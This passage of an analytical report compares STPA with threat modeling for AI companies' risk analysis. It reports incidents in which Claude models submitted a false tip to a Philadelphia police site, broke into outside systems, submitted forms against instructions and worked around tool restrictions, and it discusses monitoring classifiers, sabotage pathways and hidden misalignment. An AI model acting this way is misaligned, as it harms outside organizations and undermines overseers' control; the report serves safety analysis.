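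STPA does not require this restriction, however. Only the hazard has to lie within the system, so the losses can fall on people outside it, as with the nuclear plant. An AI company could therefore list deaths from a biological weapon as a loss and the behavior of its own service as the hazard. Mylius accepts this in principle and gives national security as an example of what a full analysis might include.

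The choice of losses affects which precautions seem worthwhile. If the worst loss listed is a lawsuit or a stolen algorithm, a company might reasonably let an agent that is behaving suspiciously finish an urgent experiment, but the same decision looks reckless if the list also includes thousands of deaths. Both analyses could contain the same hazards and commands, but people would rank them differently. Developers who already do catastrophic threat modeling have identified the missing losses and could add them.

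### A false tip to the police

The approach can be tried on real events at Anthropic in 2026. In October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude models taking actions on real websites that they should not have taken. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

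In one case, Anthropic had asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The form indicated that the sender might have information about one of the murders, as Anderson reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

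Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The STPA below is this report's own, not Anthropic's. The system is Anthropic's testing operation, and the police are outside it. The losses include wasted police time and distress to a victim's family. The hazard is that a test sends false information to a real organization. Staff control the model through its instructions and tools, and the model controls what goes into a web form. The staff learn what the model did from the test transcripts.

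The first unsafe control action is that the model submits a form with invented information to a live police site. One loss scenario starts with the staff's request for made-up tasks, which a made-up tip fits fairly well. The pages were random, so probably nobody had checked whether a form on one of them would reach a detective. Anthropic counts the submission as something Claude should not have done, and a more careful model would have stopped. But the staff could also have prevented it by giving the model copies of webpages or blocking it from submitting forms.

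Anderson mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government site instead of stopping before submission, as the staff had apparently required. An analyst who assumed the model would obey would have seen no danger, which is why Leveson and Thomas insist that an arrow on the diagram does not imply obedience.

In the second unsafe control action, the staff cut off the model's web access too late. If the transcripts recorded the false tip at the time, the information existed for weeks before anyone used it to warn the police. Feedback had also reached Anthropic late in earlier cases. The company's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch,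 and the company discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as those four. A false tip would fall below that standard, since Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe. A search for only the worst incidents can therefore miss smaller ones, even when they reveal a weakness in the same controls.

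The four break-ins are also a clear example of a wrong process model. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Tests of Claude's hacking skills would have shown that it could break into a system, but not that it would be misinformed about whether the system was real.

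Anthropic has since changed several of these control loops. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so it adds a fast command as well as faster feedback. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because a model working on live webpages is supposed to have internet access. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

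Catastrophic threat modeling would probably not have caught the false tip, because the tip was far from catastrophic and no developer has a capability threshold for filling in a web form. That is reasonable for a method meant to set priorities. But a model that can act on the outside world for weeks before anyone notices would be just as big a problem if the action were catastrophic, and the false tip revealed this while doing very little harm.

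Finding a flaw is much easier after an accident than before it, so this exercise is weak evidence that an STPA team would have predicted the tip. The June study by Carlucci and colleagues is slightly better evidence. One of its eight hazards is that an AI system operates faster than its overseers can detect and respond. The study covered coding agents, not web tests, and did not predict any particular incident, but it described the general problem a month before the tip.

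### Attackers and users outside the company

A common objection is that control theory suits an aircraft better than an AI model, because the people who would use a model to cause a catastrophe do not work for the developer and will not follow its commands. A control structure that covers only the developer might seem to leave out the greatest source of danger.

For a hosted model, this objection is only partly right, because the company controls attackers' access to the model, though not what they want. Leveson and Thomas include adversaries in the fourth step by asking how someone could fake, block or tamper with each command and each piece of feedback. In the blackout example, analysts would ask whether the attackers could return under another name after a suspension, and how the enforcement team would find out if they did.

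The objection is much stronger when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company's part of the control structure then contains only one important command, the decision to publish. STPA can still help analysts examine how the company makes that decision, including whether the people responsible see the test results in time. To judge whether publication is safe, though, analysts must know what attackers could do with the model, which requires threat modeling.

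Analysts could also model a larger system. Cloud companies, regulators and grid operators all have some control over whether an AI-assisted attack succeeds, and Mylius suggests that an STPA could include compute providers and regulators. This would cover much more of the path to a catastrophe. But no single organization could carry out all the recommendations, and a grid operator may not want to show an AI company how its protection works. A government might be better placed than a developer to lead such an analysis.

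### The cost of the method

Developers might also object that STPA takes too long in an industry that releases new models every few months. The usual counterexample is the five-month pilot at Google. If its two part-time engineers each spent half their working hours on it, the pilot took about five person-months. This is close to the four person-months that outside reviewers spent on DeepMind's scheming safety case, and very little work for a company that trains frontier models.

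The pilot is encouraging but not conclusive. It concerned the reliability of Google's services, so the engineers did not have to think about an AI system that might deceive them. The claim about which incidents STPA would have prevented is a judgment made in hindsight, and it comes from an account co-written by John Thomas, who also co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. In the handbook, they say that STPA costs much less than traditional methods, but both have an interest in the method's success.

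The work can grow quickly. Carlucci and colleagues derived about 250 loss scenarios from a model with three controllers and seven commands, and their other, governance-level model had 15 controllers. They kept their analysis abstract because a full model of monitoring, code review and access controls would have been too dense for an exploratory study. Language models can now draft many of the scenarios, but people still have to decide which ones are credible.

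A team that follows Mylius's advice to concentrate on the most worrying hazards can save effort by analyzing only the unsafe control actions that lead to them. The team would still need a detailed control structure, but it could reuse much of it for the next model, since a company's reporting lines and review procedures don't have to change with every release. Mylius recommends a trial in which one or two people analyze a single threat model and compare their findings with what the company already knows. Someone who works in system safety could learn enough STPA for this within a few weeks.

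Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can begin looking for unsafe control actions with just one controller, one command and one controlled process. A developer could start with its power to suspend an account and measure how much time passes between an alert and the suspension.

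## What completeness can mean for each method

A developer that measures how long its alerts wait has examined one command, and its managers will want to know how much is left. To find out, safety engineers use a completeness check, a procedure that shows whether they have examined every item of a defined set. An analyst who calls a hazard analysis complete could have any of four sets in mind:

- all the losses, such as a long power outage
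- all the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as an AI service helping a user attack a grid
- all the unsafe control actions in a given control structure, such as suspending the attacker's account too late
- all the causes of those actions, such as a growing queue of alerts

STPA provides a mechanical check only for unsafe control actions. For losses, hazards and causes, analysts rely on judgment and review, much as threat modelers do for their scenarios.

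### A table with 100 cells

STPA analysts usually record unsafe control actions in a table, with a row for each command and a column for each of the four ways it can be unsafe. A control structure with 25 commands gives them 100 questions to answer. If they skip one, they leave a blank cell that even someone who knows nothing about the system can see. If they decide that a question does not apply, as Mylius does for the duration of a command that resets an AI agent's memory, they have to write that down, and a reviewer can then challenge it.

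Leveson and Thomas call the four columns "provably complete". The basic reason is that a controller either gives a command or does not. Thomas uses only those two cases in a mathematical version of the method, and adds timing as a detail of the commands that a controller gives.

A filled cell proves less than a blank one because it may still omit unsafe actions that belong there. An aircraft's braking computer might brake during takeoff, brake too gently after landing, or brake harder on one side and turn the aircraft. These all belong in the same cell, so analysts who thought only of takeoff could still fill the table. Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands, which give 28 cells. The count of 22 doesn't show how many cells they filled, because one cell can hold several actions or none.

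Thomas narrows this gap by generating the situations mechanically. In a train-door example, the hazards are that the doors close on somebody, open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or keep passengers from getting out in an emergency. These hazards depend on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether somebody is in the doorway. Each of these four facts has two values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 situations. The door controller might or might not give the command to open in each situation, which makes 32 combinations. A computer can list them all, and engineers then cross out the harmless ones. Thomas calls this a "trimming exercise" because the team never has to think of a new combination.

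Working through every combination forces engineers to consider awkward ones. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors could kill passengers and so could keeping them shut. Thomas shows that a computer can flag any case where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous. The engineers then have to change the design, perhaps by letting passengers escape into the next car.

However, the guarantee covers only combinations of the hazards, controllers, commands and relevant facts that the engineers supplied. If nobody had thought about the doorway, the computer would have listed eight situations instead of 16, and the engineers could still have completed every row.

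### What a full table leaves open

The most obvious gap is a missing controller. Suppose the analysts forgot the staff who protect the model's weights, so the table lists only 25 of the company's 30 commands. All 100 cells in the table are full, but nobody has asked the 20 questions about the other five commands.

A badly drawn system boundary has the same effect. Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests an outside partner built for Anthropic. If analysts had drawn the boundary around only Anthropic's staff, the table would have had no row for the partner's commands.

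An omitted loss is harder to spot, because including it can change the answers in cells that look finished. In Thomas's example, doors staying shut at an ordinary station stop is not hazardous, because the analysis covers only injuries and people trapped in an emergency. Thomas notes that the answer would change if the losses included inconvenience to passengers. Similarly, an AI company that listed only catastrophes could consider an agent submitting a false tip to the police and mark it "not hazardous".

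STPA has some protection against such mistakes. Leveson and Thomas tell reviewers to check that every physical process has a controller, and that each controller has the commands and feedback its responsibilities require. An unsafe action that leads to no listed hazard may reveal a missing hazard, as the locked-out grid operator did in the blackout example. Even if analysts mislabel a command as feedback, they should find the same problems when they look for causes. But these checks compare one part of the analysis with another, so they are unlikely to catch something missing from every part.

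Completeness is hardest to achieve for causes. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA ensures an analysis includes "all potential causal factors in losses", but their own list of reasons why a braking computer might not detect that an aircraft has landed, which includes a wet runway, a crosswind and a failed sensor, ends with "Etc." Mylius points to a more structured way of building loss scenarios that appeared in 2024 and should improve coverage. It can help analysts consider every kind of cause, but they still can't list every individual cause, such as every reason a tired reviewer might misread an alert.

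Older methods also differ on completeness. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, argue for STPA but say that an extended form of FMEA has its own completeness check. Engineers can list a rocket's main functions, divide each into smaller ones, and check at every level that they have left nothing out. Rising and Leveson add that engineers often do this too late to guide the design.

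Fault trees have no comparable check. Thomas reproduces a published tree in which air traffic controllers might fail to notice a dangerous difference in speed between two aircraft. The tree includes the possibility that they check the difference incorrectly, but not that they never check it. A column for missing actions is meant to expose this kind of omission.

### What check a list of threat scenarios allows

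Threat modelers can check some things mechanically. A reader of Meta's framework can confirm that each of its eight outcomes has at least one threat scenario, and Meta's staff can confirm that each enabling capability has a test. But nobody can tell from the twelve published scenarios whether any are missing. No rule determines how many scenarios an outcome should have, as one does for the 100 questions produced from 25 commands.

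The experts at a developer's workshop know things that no table could supply, such as which step of making a weapon beginners usually fail at. However, a workshop ends when the participants run out of time or ideas, and they may run out of ideas because they all overlook the same things.

Two separate workshops would provide a rough measure of how many scenarios are missing. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and another lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing.

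This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to think of. Neither assumption is likely to hold, since experts read the same papers and the strangest scenarios are the hardest to imagine. Both problems would usually make the estimate too low, so a large estimate would be a useful warning, but a small one would be only weak evidence that the teams had found most of the scenarios.

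Developers can also use a taxonomy, a set of categories into which they sort risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews taxonomies among other techniques. A taxonomy helps analysts consider areas they might have skipped, but it can easily look complete when it isn't. For example, a grid of three kinds of attacker and four kinds of weapon looks much like an STPA table once analysts have filled all 12 cells. But the rows of an STPA table come from a model of a particular organization, and an employee can check that model against the organization, while nobody can check a taxonomy's categories against the set of all possible catastrophes.

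Broad categories make the problem worse, because a single phishing scenario is enough to fill a cell marked "cyberattack". A taxonomy can also leave out hazards, as Google DeepMind's three categories left out ordinary mistakes. Adding an "other" category makes any taxonomy formally complete, but it doesn't help analysts think of anything to put there.

### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difficulty is the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. According to the paper, analysts cannot fill in the "catastrophic event space", the set of large-scale harms to which they would like to assign probabilities. Drug regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage people's livers, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. For frontier AI, analysts often know neither what the harm would be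 nor how often it would occur. Probability theory cannot supply the missing descriptions, because it assigns probabilities to outcomes that somebody has already defined.

People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. Rising and Leveson describe a similar weakness in the preliminary hazard analysis of rockets. Engineers begin with standard hazards and the accident records of similar vehicles, so their estimates are of little use when the new rocket is very different. AI developers have even less evidence to work from, since AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

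Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group regularly write detailed accounts of imaginary catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Their precedent is an American program that requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One scenario is a car bomb containing radioactive cesium in Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

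Each round identifies some previously unimagined events. It matters that underwriters, rather than the scenario writers, estimate the probabilities, because people who invent a frightening story may not be the best judges of how likely it is. The underwriters' estimates can reduce alarm as well as complacency. The proposal should give developers a longer and better list of scenarios, but they cannot check whether the list is complete because they cannot count the events that remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

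STPA analysts avoid part of this problem by starting with losses instead of events. "Loss of life" covers every catastrophe that kills people, including those nobody has imagined, so a short list of losses can come much closer to completeness than a long list of scenarios. Some safeguards also work against attacks that nobody predicted, such as a company's ability to suspend any account within a minute. But analysts face the same limit on imagination when they list hazards, and STPA has no method for discovering them.

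### The evidence that STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas offer little published support for their claim that STPA outdid the older methods in every comparison. In their footnote, they name no studies and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) provide more independent evidence in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analyzed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know what the experiment was meant to test.

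| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements and the time taken were statistically significant. STPA did best on both measures of coverage but took 32 percent longer than fault trees, which goes against the handbook's claim that STPA costs much less than traditional methods. But the students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might work faster.

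Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that someone found. Here the total includes only what the students reported, so a requirement that every group missed doesn't lower any method's share. The three shares also add up to 100 percent, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods counted twice. The coverage figures therefore show which method produced the longest lists, but not whether the STPA lists contained everything in the others.

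Part of STPA's lead may also come from the extra time. Per hour of work, the STPA groups reported only about 10 percent more requirements than the FMEA groups. The types of requirement came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favored STPA on that measure. Each group wrote one joint report per task, so the coverage results rest on just three reports per method. The experiment is good evidence that beginners list more software requirements with STPA than with fault trees, but it is much weaker evidence about completeness.

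Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the two methods performed similarly on a car's collision avoidance system. Sulaman and others had published an STPA of the system in 2014, and the new team carried out an FMEA to compare with it. The FMEA covered software defects and faulty interfaces as well as broken parts, which may explain the similar performance. The comparison was qualitative and covered only one system, but its result does not fit the handbook's claim that STPA found many more scenarios every time.

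Comparing two lists can show that one is longer, but not what both have missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a better test, which compares the causes that analysts identified with the hazards that people report over the system's lifetime. Leveson and Thomas mention similar comparisons, in which the analysts did not know about a past accident and only STPA found its cause.

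AI developers could run the same test on a larger scale. They could write an STPA and a set of threat scenarios at the start of a year, leave both unchanged, and count how many of the year's incidents each had covered. These incidents would mostly be minor, so the test would measure coverage of everyday failures of control better than coverage of catastrophes. It would still be fairer than judging either method by accidents the analysts already know about.

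### How much depends on the analysts

Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly produce a different control structure and different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which they say make analysts' judgments open to inspection but don't eliminate them. They also warn that the language model they used to draft loss scenarios may have skewed which ones they considered, so they offer the results as candidates, not a complete list.

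The two published STPAs of AI companies show roughly how large such differences can be. Both concern an AI agent that writes code inside the company.

| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control structure | 14 entities, including the internet | 3 controllers and the codebase |
| Hazards | 18 | 8 |
| Losses | 6 | 6 |
| Main concern | Stolen intellectual property | Stolen intellectual property and loss of human control |

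Carlucci and colleagues regard the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure as the loss most distinctive to this setting. It is not one of Mylius's six losses. The closest of those is a loss of operational capacity, such as damage to the company's file network, but a company could lose control of a network that still worked perfectly.

The contrast is partly due to different aims, since Mylius was analyzing an existing scenario about stolen code while Carlucci and colleagues were studying loss of control. Even so, either team could have filled every cell of its table without noticing that it had left out something the other included. Two teams at the same developer could draw their control structures separately and compare them before filling in any cells. Threat modelers vary in the same way, and when they publish only their final scenarios, outsiders are less able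 to see where their judgments differed.

### Whether a few severe scenarios matter more

Developers can reply that they never aimed for full coverage, because a few very severe scenarios matter more than everything else. Suppose, for example, that each year one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, and each of 50 lesser dangers has a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten. The severe scenario accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year and the others for five in total (50 × 0.01 × 10), so a team with limited time should start with the severe one.

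Mylius partly agrees, as the advice to concentrate on the most worrying hazards shows. An STPA team can follow that advice and keep its completeness check by working through all 100 questions about the control structure, but asking only whether each command could contribute to mass deaths. The analysis then covers a narrower subject systematically.

The same arithmetic also shows a weakness in the developers' reply. Severity is a good reason to leave out small harms, but it doesn't show that the list of large ones is complete. A second scenario as severe as the first would add another 1,000 expected deaths, whether or not anyone had listed it. Developers can rank only the scenarios they have thought of, and missing one matters more when the danger is concentrated in a few catastrophes.

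A developer's methods may fail to show how large a danger is, even when that danger is on the list. In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

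METR's doubt is about the evidence as a whole and does not identify a missing scenario. It still counts against relying on a short list, because misalignment is one of the few severe dangers Anthropic has chosen to focus on. Unpublished examples also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An STPA team could trace which commands depend on that monitoring and what would happen if it missed something, but would need other methods to find out whether a model was hiding its intentions.

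## Traceability from a loss to its safeguards

If a company learns that its monitoring misses one dangerous conversation in ten, its staff need to know which dangers have become more likely. They can find out quickly only if somebody recorded which dangers the monitoring was meant to reduce. Safety engineers use the term traceability for recorded links between each loss and the safeguards that help prevent it, which a reader can follow in either direction.

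Links between losses and safeguards let a reader check whether anything prevents a given loss. They also let an engineer see which losses would become more likely without a particular safeguard, such as an expensive filter that managers want to remove. Outside reviewers depend on these links because the reviewers were not there when the analysts made their decisions. Every result of an STPA leads back to at least one loss, so analysts can rank the results by ranking the losses, as Leveson and Thomas point out. After a change to the system, staff can follow the links to find what they must redo.

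### The bracket notation

STPA analysts give every loss, hazard and constraint a code. After each item, they list in brackets the codes of the items it traces back to. One hazard in Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example concerns V1, the point in a takeoff after which the aircraft can no longer stop safely.

| Level | Item | Leads back to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: Loss of life or injury | |
| Hazard | H-4: An aircraft on the ground gets too near another object | L-1, L-2, L-5 |
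| Sub-hazard | H-4.3: The aircraft slows down after V1 during takeoff | H-4 |
| Constraint | SC-6.3: Nothing may slow the aircraft after V1 during takeoff | H-4.3 |
| Responsibility | R-5: The crew decide when the aircraft needs to brake | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |

R-5 has two codes because one responsibility can serve several constraints. SC-6.1 requires the aircraft to slow down promptly after landing or an abandoned takeoff.

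Leveson and Thomas list eight responsibilities for the brakes, the braking computer and the crew. Only R-5, a crew responsibility, traces back to SC-6.3, the rule against braking after V1. Reading down the chain therefore shows that, at this stage, the rule depends entirely on the crew, although the computer can also apply the brakes. The analysts close this gap in STPA's third step by writing a rule that the computer must not brake during a normal takeoff.

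Engineers can trace the chain upward after a change. Suppose an airline wants to fit a different wheel-speed sensor. The computer uses wheel speed to detect a skid and pulse the brakes (R-3). That responsibility leads back to a constraint on uneven braking, then to a sub-hazard in which uneven braking steers the aircraft toward other objects, and then to the losses. The engineers therefore know to start by re-examining skids.

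A bracket shows only that somebody thought two items were connected. The handbook links H-4 to injury, damage to the aircraft and unhappy customers, but not to L-3, damage to objects outside the vehicle, even though an aircraft that hit a fuel truck would surely damage the truck. The omission does no harm because the handbook's lists are only illustrations, and the codes let a reader spot it in seconds.

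### Hazard logs and risk registers

Analysts use brackets to record how the parts of an analysis are connected. Safety engineers use a hazard log to track what people have done about each hazard. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a tool for tracking the hazards an organization must address, often linked to a tracking system that assigns the work. A risk register similarly lists the risks an organization has identified.

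A list of dangers is not enough for someone who has to check or update it later. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should also document the scope and assumptions of the search for risks, the methods used, and each change over time. For the company with the growing queue of alerts, an entry might contain the following:

- **Risk:** the service helps a user attack a power grid because the team suspends the account too late
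- **Scope:** the hosted model only, not stolen weights
- **Assumptions:** attackers need the model for three days, and no more than 500 alerts arrive each day
- **Method:** an STPA of the power to suspend accounts
- **Version:** 2, revised after the company hired more reviewers

When a new model raises the number of alerts to 600 a day, anyone who reads this entry can see that an assumption has failed. If the entry contained only the risk and the word "controlled", they would have no way to see this from it.

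Developers in safety-critical industries also document what they have done about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept it or reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might work for weapons knowledge that a model learns from its training data and the developer cannot fully remove. The developer trains the model on human feedback to make it less willing to share the knowledge, then adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect. But training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so the risk owner must decide whether to accept that risk too. A good log would link the training to both the weapons knowledge and the flattery.

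Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs, because they publish test results, safety concerns and system cards (reports on individual models). These contain much of what a hazard log needs. But a system card describes a model around the time of its release, whereas a hazard log has to stay up to date for as long as the system is in use.

Developers are better at recording versions of their policies. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one web page, with marked-up changes for four of them. In May 2025, it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A reader who had counted on that standard to stop an employee from stealing a model's weights could find the change and its date.

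### From an STPA to a safety case

Mylius proposes a pattern for turning the results of an STPA into a safety case, in which each level of the analysis supplies the claims for one level of the argument. Applied to the blackout example, it might look like this:

| STPA level | Claim in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The AI service is safe to offer to the public |
| Loss | The service will not contribute to a long power outage |
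| Hazard | The service does not help users attack a grid |
| Control action | The enforcement team stops such help by suspending accounts |
| Unsafe control action | The team does not suspend an attacker's account too late |
| Loss scenario | Serious alerts do not wait in a queue for days |
| Evidence | Records show that reviewers handle every serious alert within an hour |

A real case would branch at every level, since the service could contribute to several losses and the team could misuse each command in several ways. A skeptical reader can start at the top and follow the support for each claim down to a record they can inspect. If that record later shows alerts waiting for two days, the company can work back up to find which claims have lost their support, and can keep the claims on other branches.

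Mylius's pattern also requires an argument between each level and the next. This guards against a fault that Feakins and colleagues find in one published argument for AI safety, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it.

Mylius says the pattern can build confidence that a safety case has not missed any causes of a loss. Any gap in the STPA will still carry over into the safety case.

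### Tracing one threat model through a risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first risk report under the current generation of its policy. In one of the report's four threat models, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The executive summary describes the threat, the relevant models, their capabilities and the safeguards, and gives an overall rating. It compares Claude Opus 4.6, which has stronger protections, with Claude Sonnet 4, which has weaker ones.

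The table traces this threat model through the summary only. A 17-page chapter covers the threat in more depth, so a link marked "absent" is missing from the summary but may appear elsewhere in the report.

| Link | What Anthropic writes in the summary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe to scenario | Small groups might use AI to obtain weapons and cause catastrophic harm | Stated, but without the steps |
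| Scenario to capability | Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry | Implied: the reader must guess which knowledge the group lacks |
| Capability to threshold | Sonnet 4 is noticeably weaker and has fewer protections | Implied: a threshold seems to lie between the two models |
| Threshold to test | "Evaluations" show what the models know | Absent: no named test or passing score |
| Threshold to safeguard | The stronger protections include filters, user vetting and security for the weights | Stated |

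The links are clearest at the two ends and weakest in the middle, in the reasoning from harm to capability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends much more detailed scenarios for cyberattacks, partly so that testers can use them to check whether the safeguards work. Each should specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The summary's one-sentence weapons scenario lacks the detail needed to design such a test.

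Tracing backward is also hard. A reader can guess that the filters block dangerous answers, and that security for the weights keeps thieves from running the model without the filters. But the summary doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes to the rating of "very low but not negligible", so an outsider could not tell whether the rating should change if Anthropic weakened one of them.

The report's chapter on sabotage by AI models is easier to follow. Anthropic assesses eight pathways separately, including one in which a model poisons the training data of its successors. It also links sabotage to the other catastrophes by focusing on sabotage that would make one of them at least 50 percent more likely. For example, sabotage that raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 3 percent would meet that threshold. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post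 about Anthropic's August report, similarly finds that Anthropic sets out the threat from misalignment more formally than the threats from weapons and automated research.

Even a short summary can let outsiders find a flaw. Anthropic describes the threat from automated research as AI that rapidly accelerates technical progress, but its reassurance is that Opus 4.6 is far from able to automate the work fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced every researcher. A non-specialist could also have noticed the mismatch by comparing two entries in the same column of the summary.

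### After a new tool or a new group of users

Suppose Opus 4.6 gained a tool for ordering chemicals. A reader of the summary would know little more than that the weapons rating needed another look. The entry on capabilities covers knowledge, not tools. Without the steps of the scenario, the reader could not tell which step had become easier or which test Anthropic should repeat. The reader also could not tell from the summary whether the filters would stop an order or only a dangerous answer.

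A wider group of users would be easier to deal with, because the summary lists manual vetting as a safeguard for users whom Anthropic exempts from the filters. A reader could at least ask whether that vetting covers the new users. This question matters in practice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company's model Fable 5 hands over requests about subjects such as virology to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic plans to give trusted biologists fuller access, and for those users, safety would depend more on how well it had checked who they were.

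Anthropic had already overlooked one large group, the contractors who gave feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking filters did not run on the contractors' platforms for eleven months, until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, often too loosely to stop even low-skilled attackers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted reviewers to dangerous conversations.

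Anthropic later used an AI model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its February report had not considered the feedback platforms and raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

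If a register had listed "the filters check all outside users" as an assumption, someone would have had a specific statement to verify. That might not have been enough, because the person checking would still have had to know about the platforms. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers have no standard way to list the outside organizations and components they depend on, which creates blind spots where these connect. Traceability would have been more useful after Anthropic found the gap, because staff could have looked up and reconsidered every conclusion that depended on the filters.

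### Withheld details and confidential review

Developers have a good reason to leave gaps in what they publish, because a complete weapons scenario would show an attacker which steps are hardest and how a model could help with them. Anthropic says it redacts passages from its risk reports that would make misuse more likely, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Preventing misuse is the stronger reason because it protects the public as well as the company.

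A developer could still publish the links without the details. Mylius's paper, for example, happens to list the codes of 12 hazards after its entry for a delayed shutdown, but it describes only four of its 18 hazards. A reader can see that the delay contributes to hazard H14 without learning what H14 is. An AI company could similarly show that step 4 of a secret scenario has two tests and one safeguard. It would have to be careful about revealing steps with no safeguard, since an attacker would look for those.

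Developers can also reply that their internal records are better than their public ones. That may be true, just as companies may have assigned duties internally without naming the owners in public documents. But fuller records can also be less reassuring. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, Claude's review found the section it covered largely faithful, but one part more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A 24-minute review by the company's own model is weak evidence that the report is sound, but the criticisms carry more weight because Anthropic accepted them.

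Outside reviewers who see the confidential records can check whether each scenario has a test, whether the test results support the rating, and whether the published version is a fair summary. Anthropic also asks reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate. Their findings can be unfavorable to the company, as METR's were on Anthropic's monitoring.

Reviewers are less likely to find something the developer has left out of its own records. Anyone who compared the February report with the analysis behind it could have found no broken links and still missed the contractors. To discover them, a reviewer would have needed to examine the systems directly or ask for a list of everyone who could use the models.

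When a review is confidential, the public also has to trust the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the August report on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Reviewers can test that assumption. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not yet requested one.

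A review also goes out of date. METR's assessment of the automated research section covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers assessing the newer model would have much less to redo if Anthropic's records showed which conclusions depended on the older models' limits.

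## Risk models with scenarios and probabilities but no control structure

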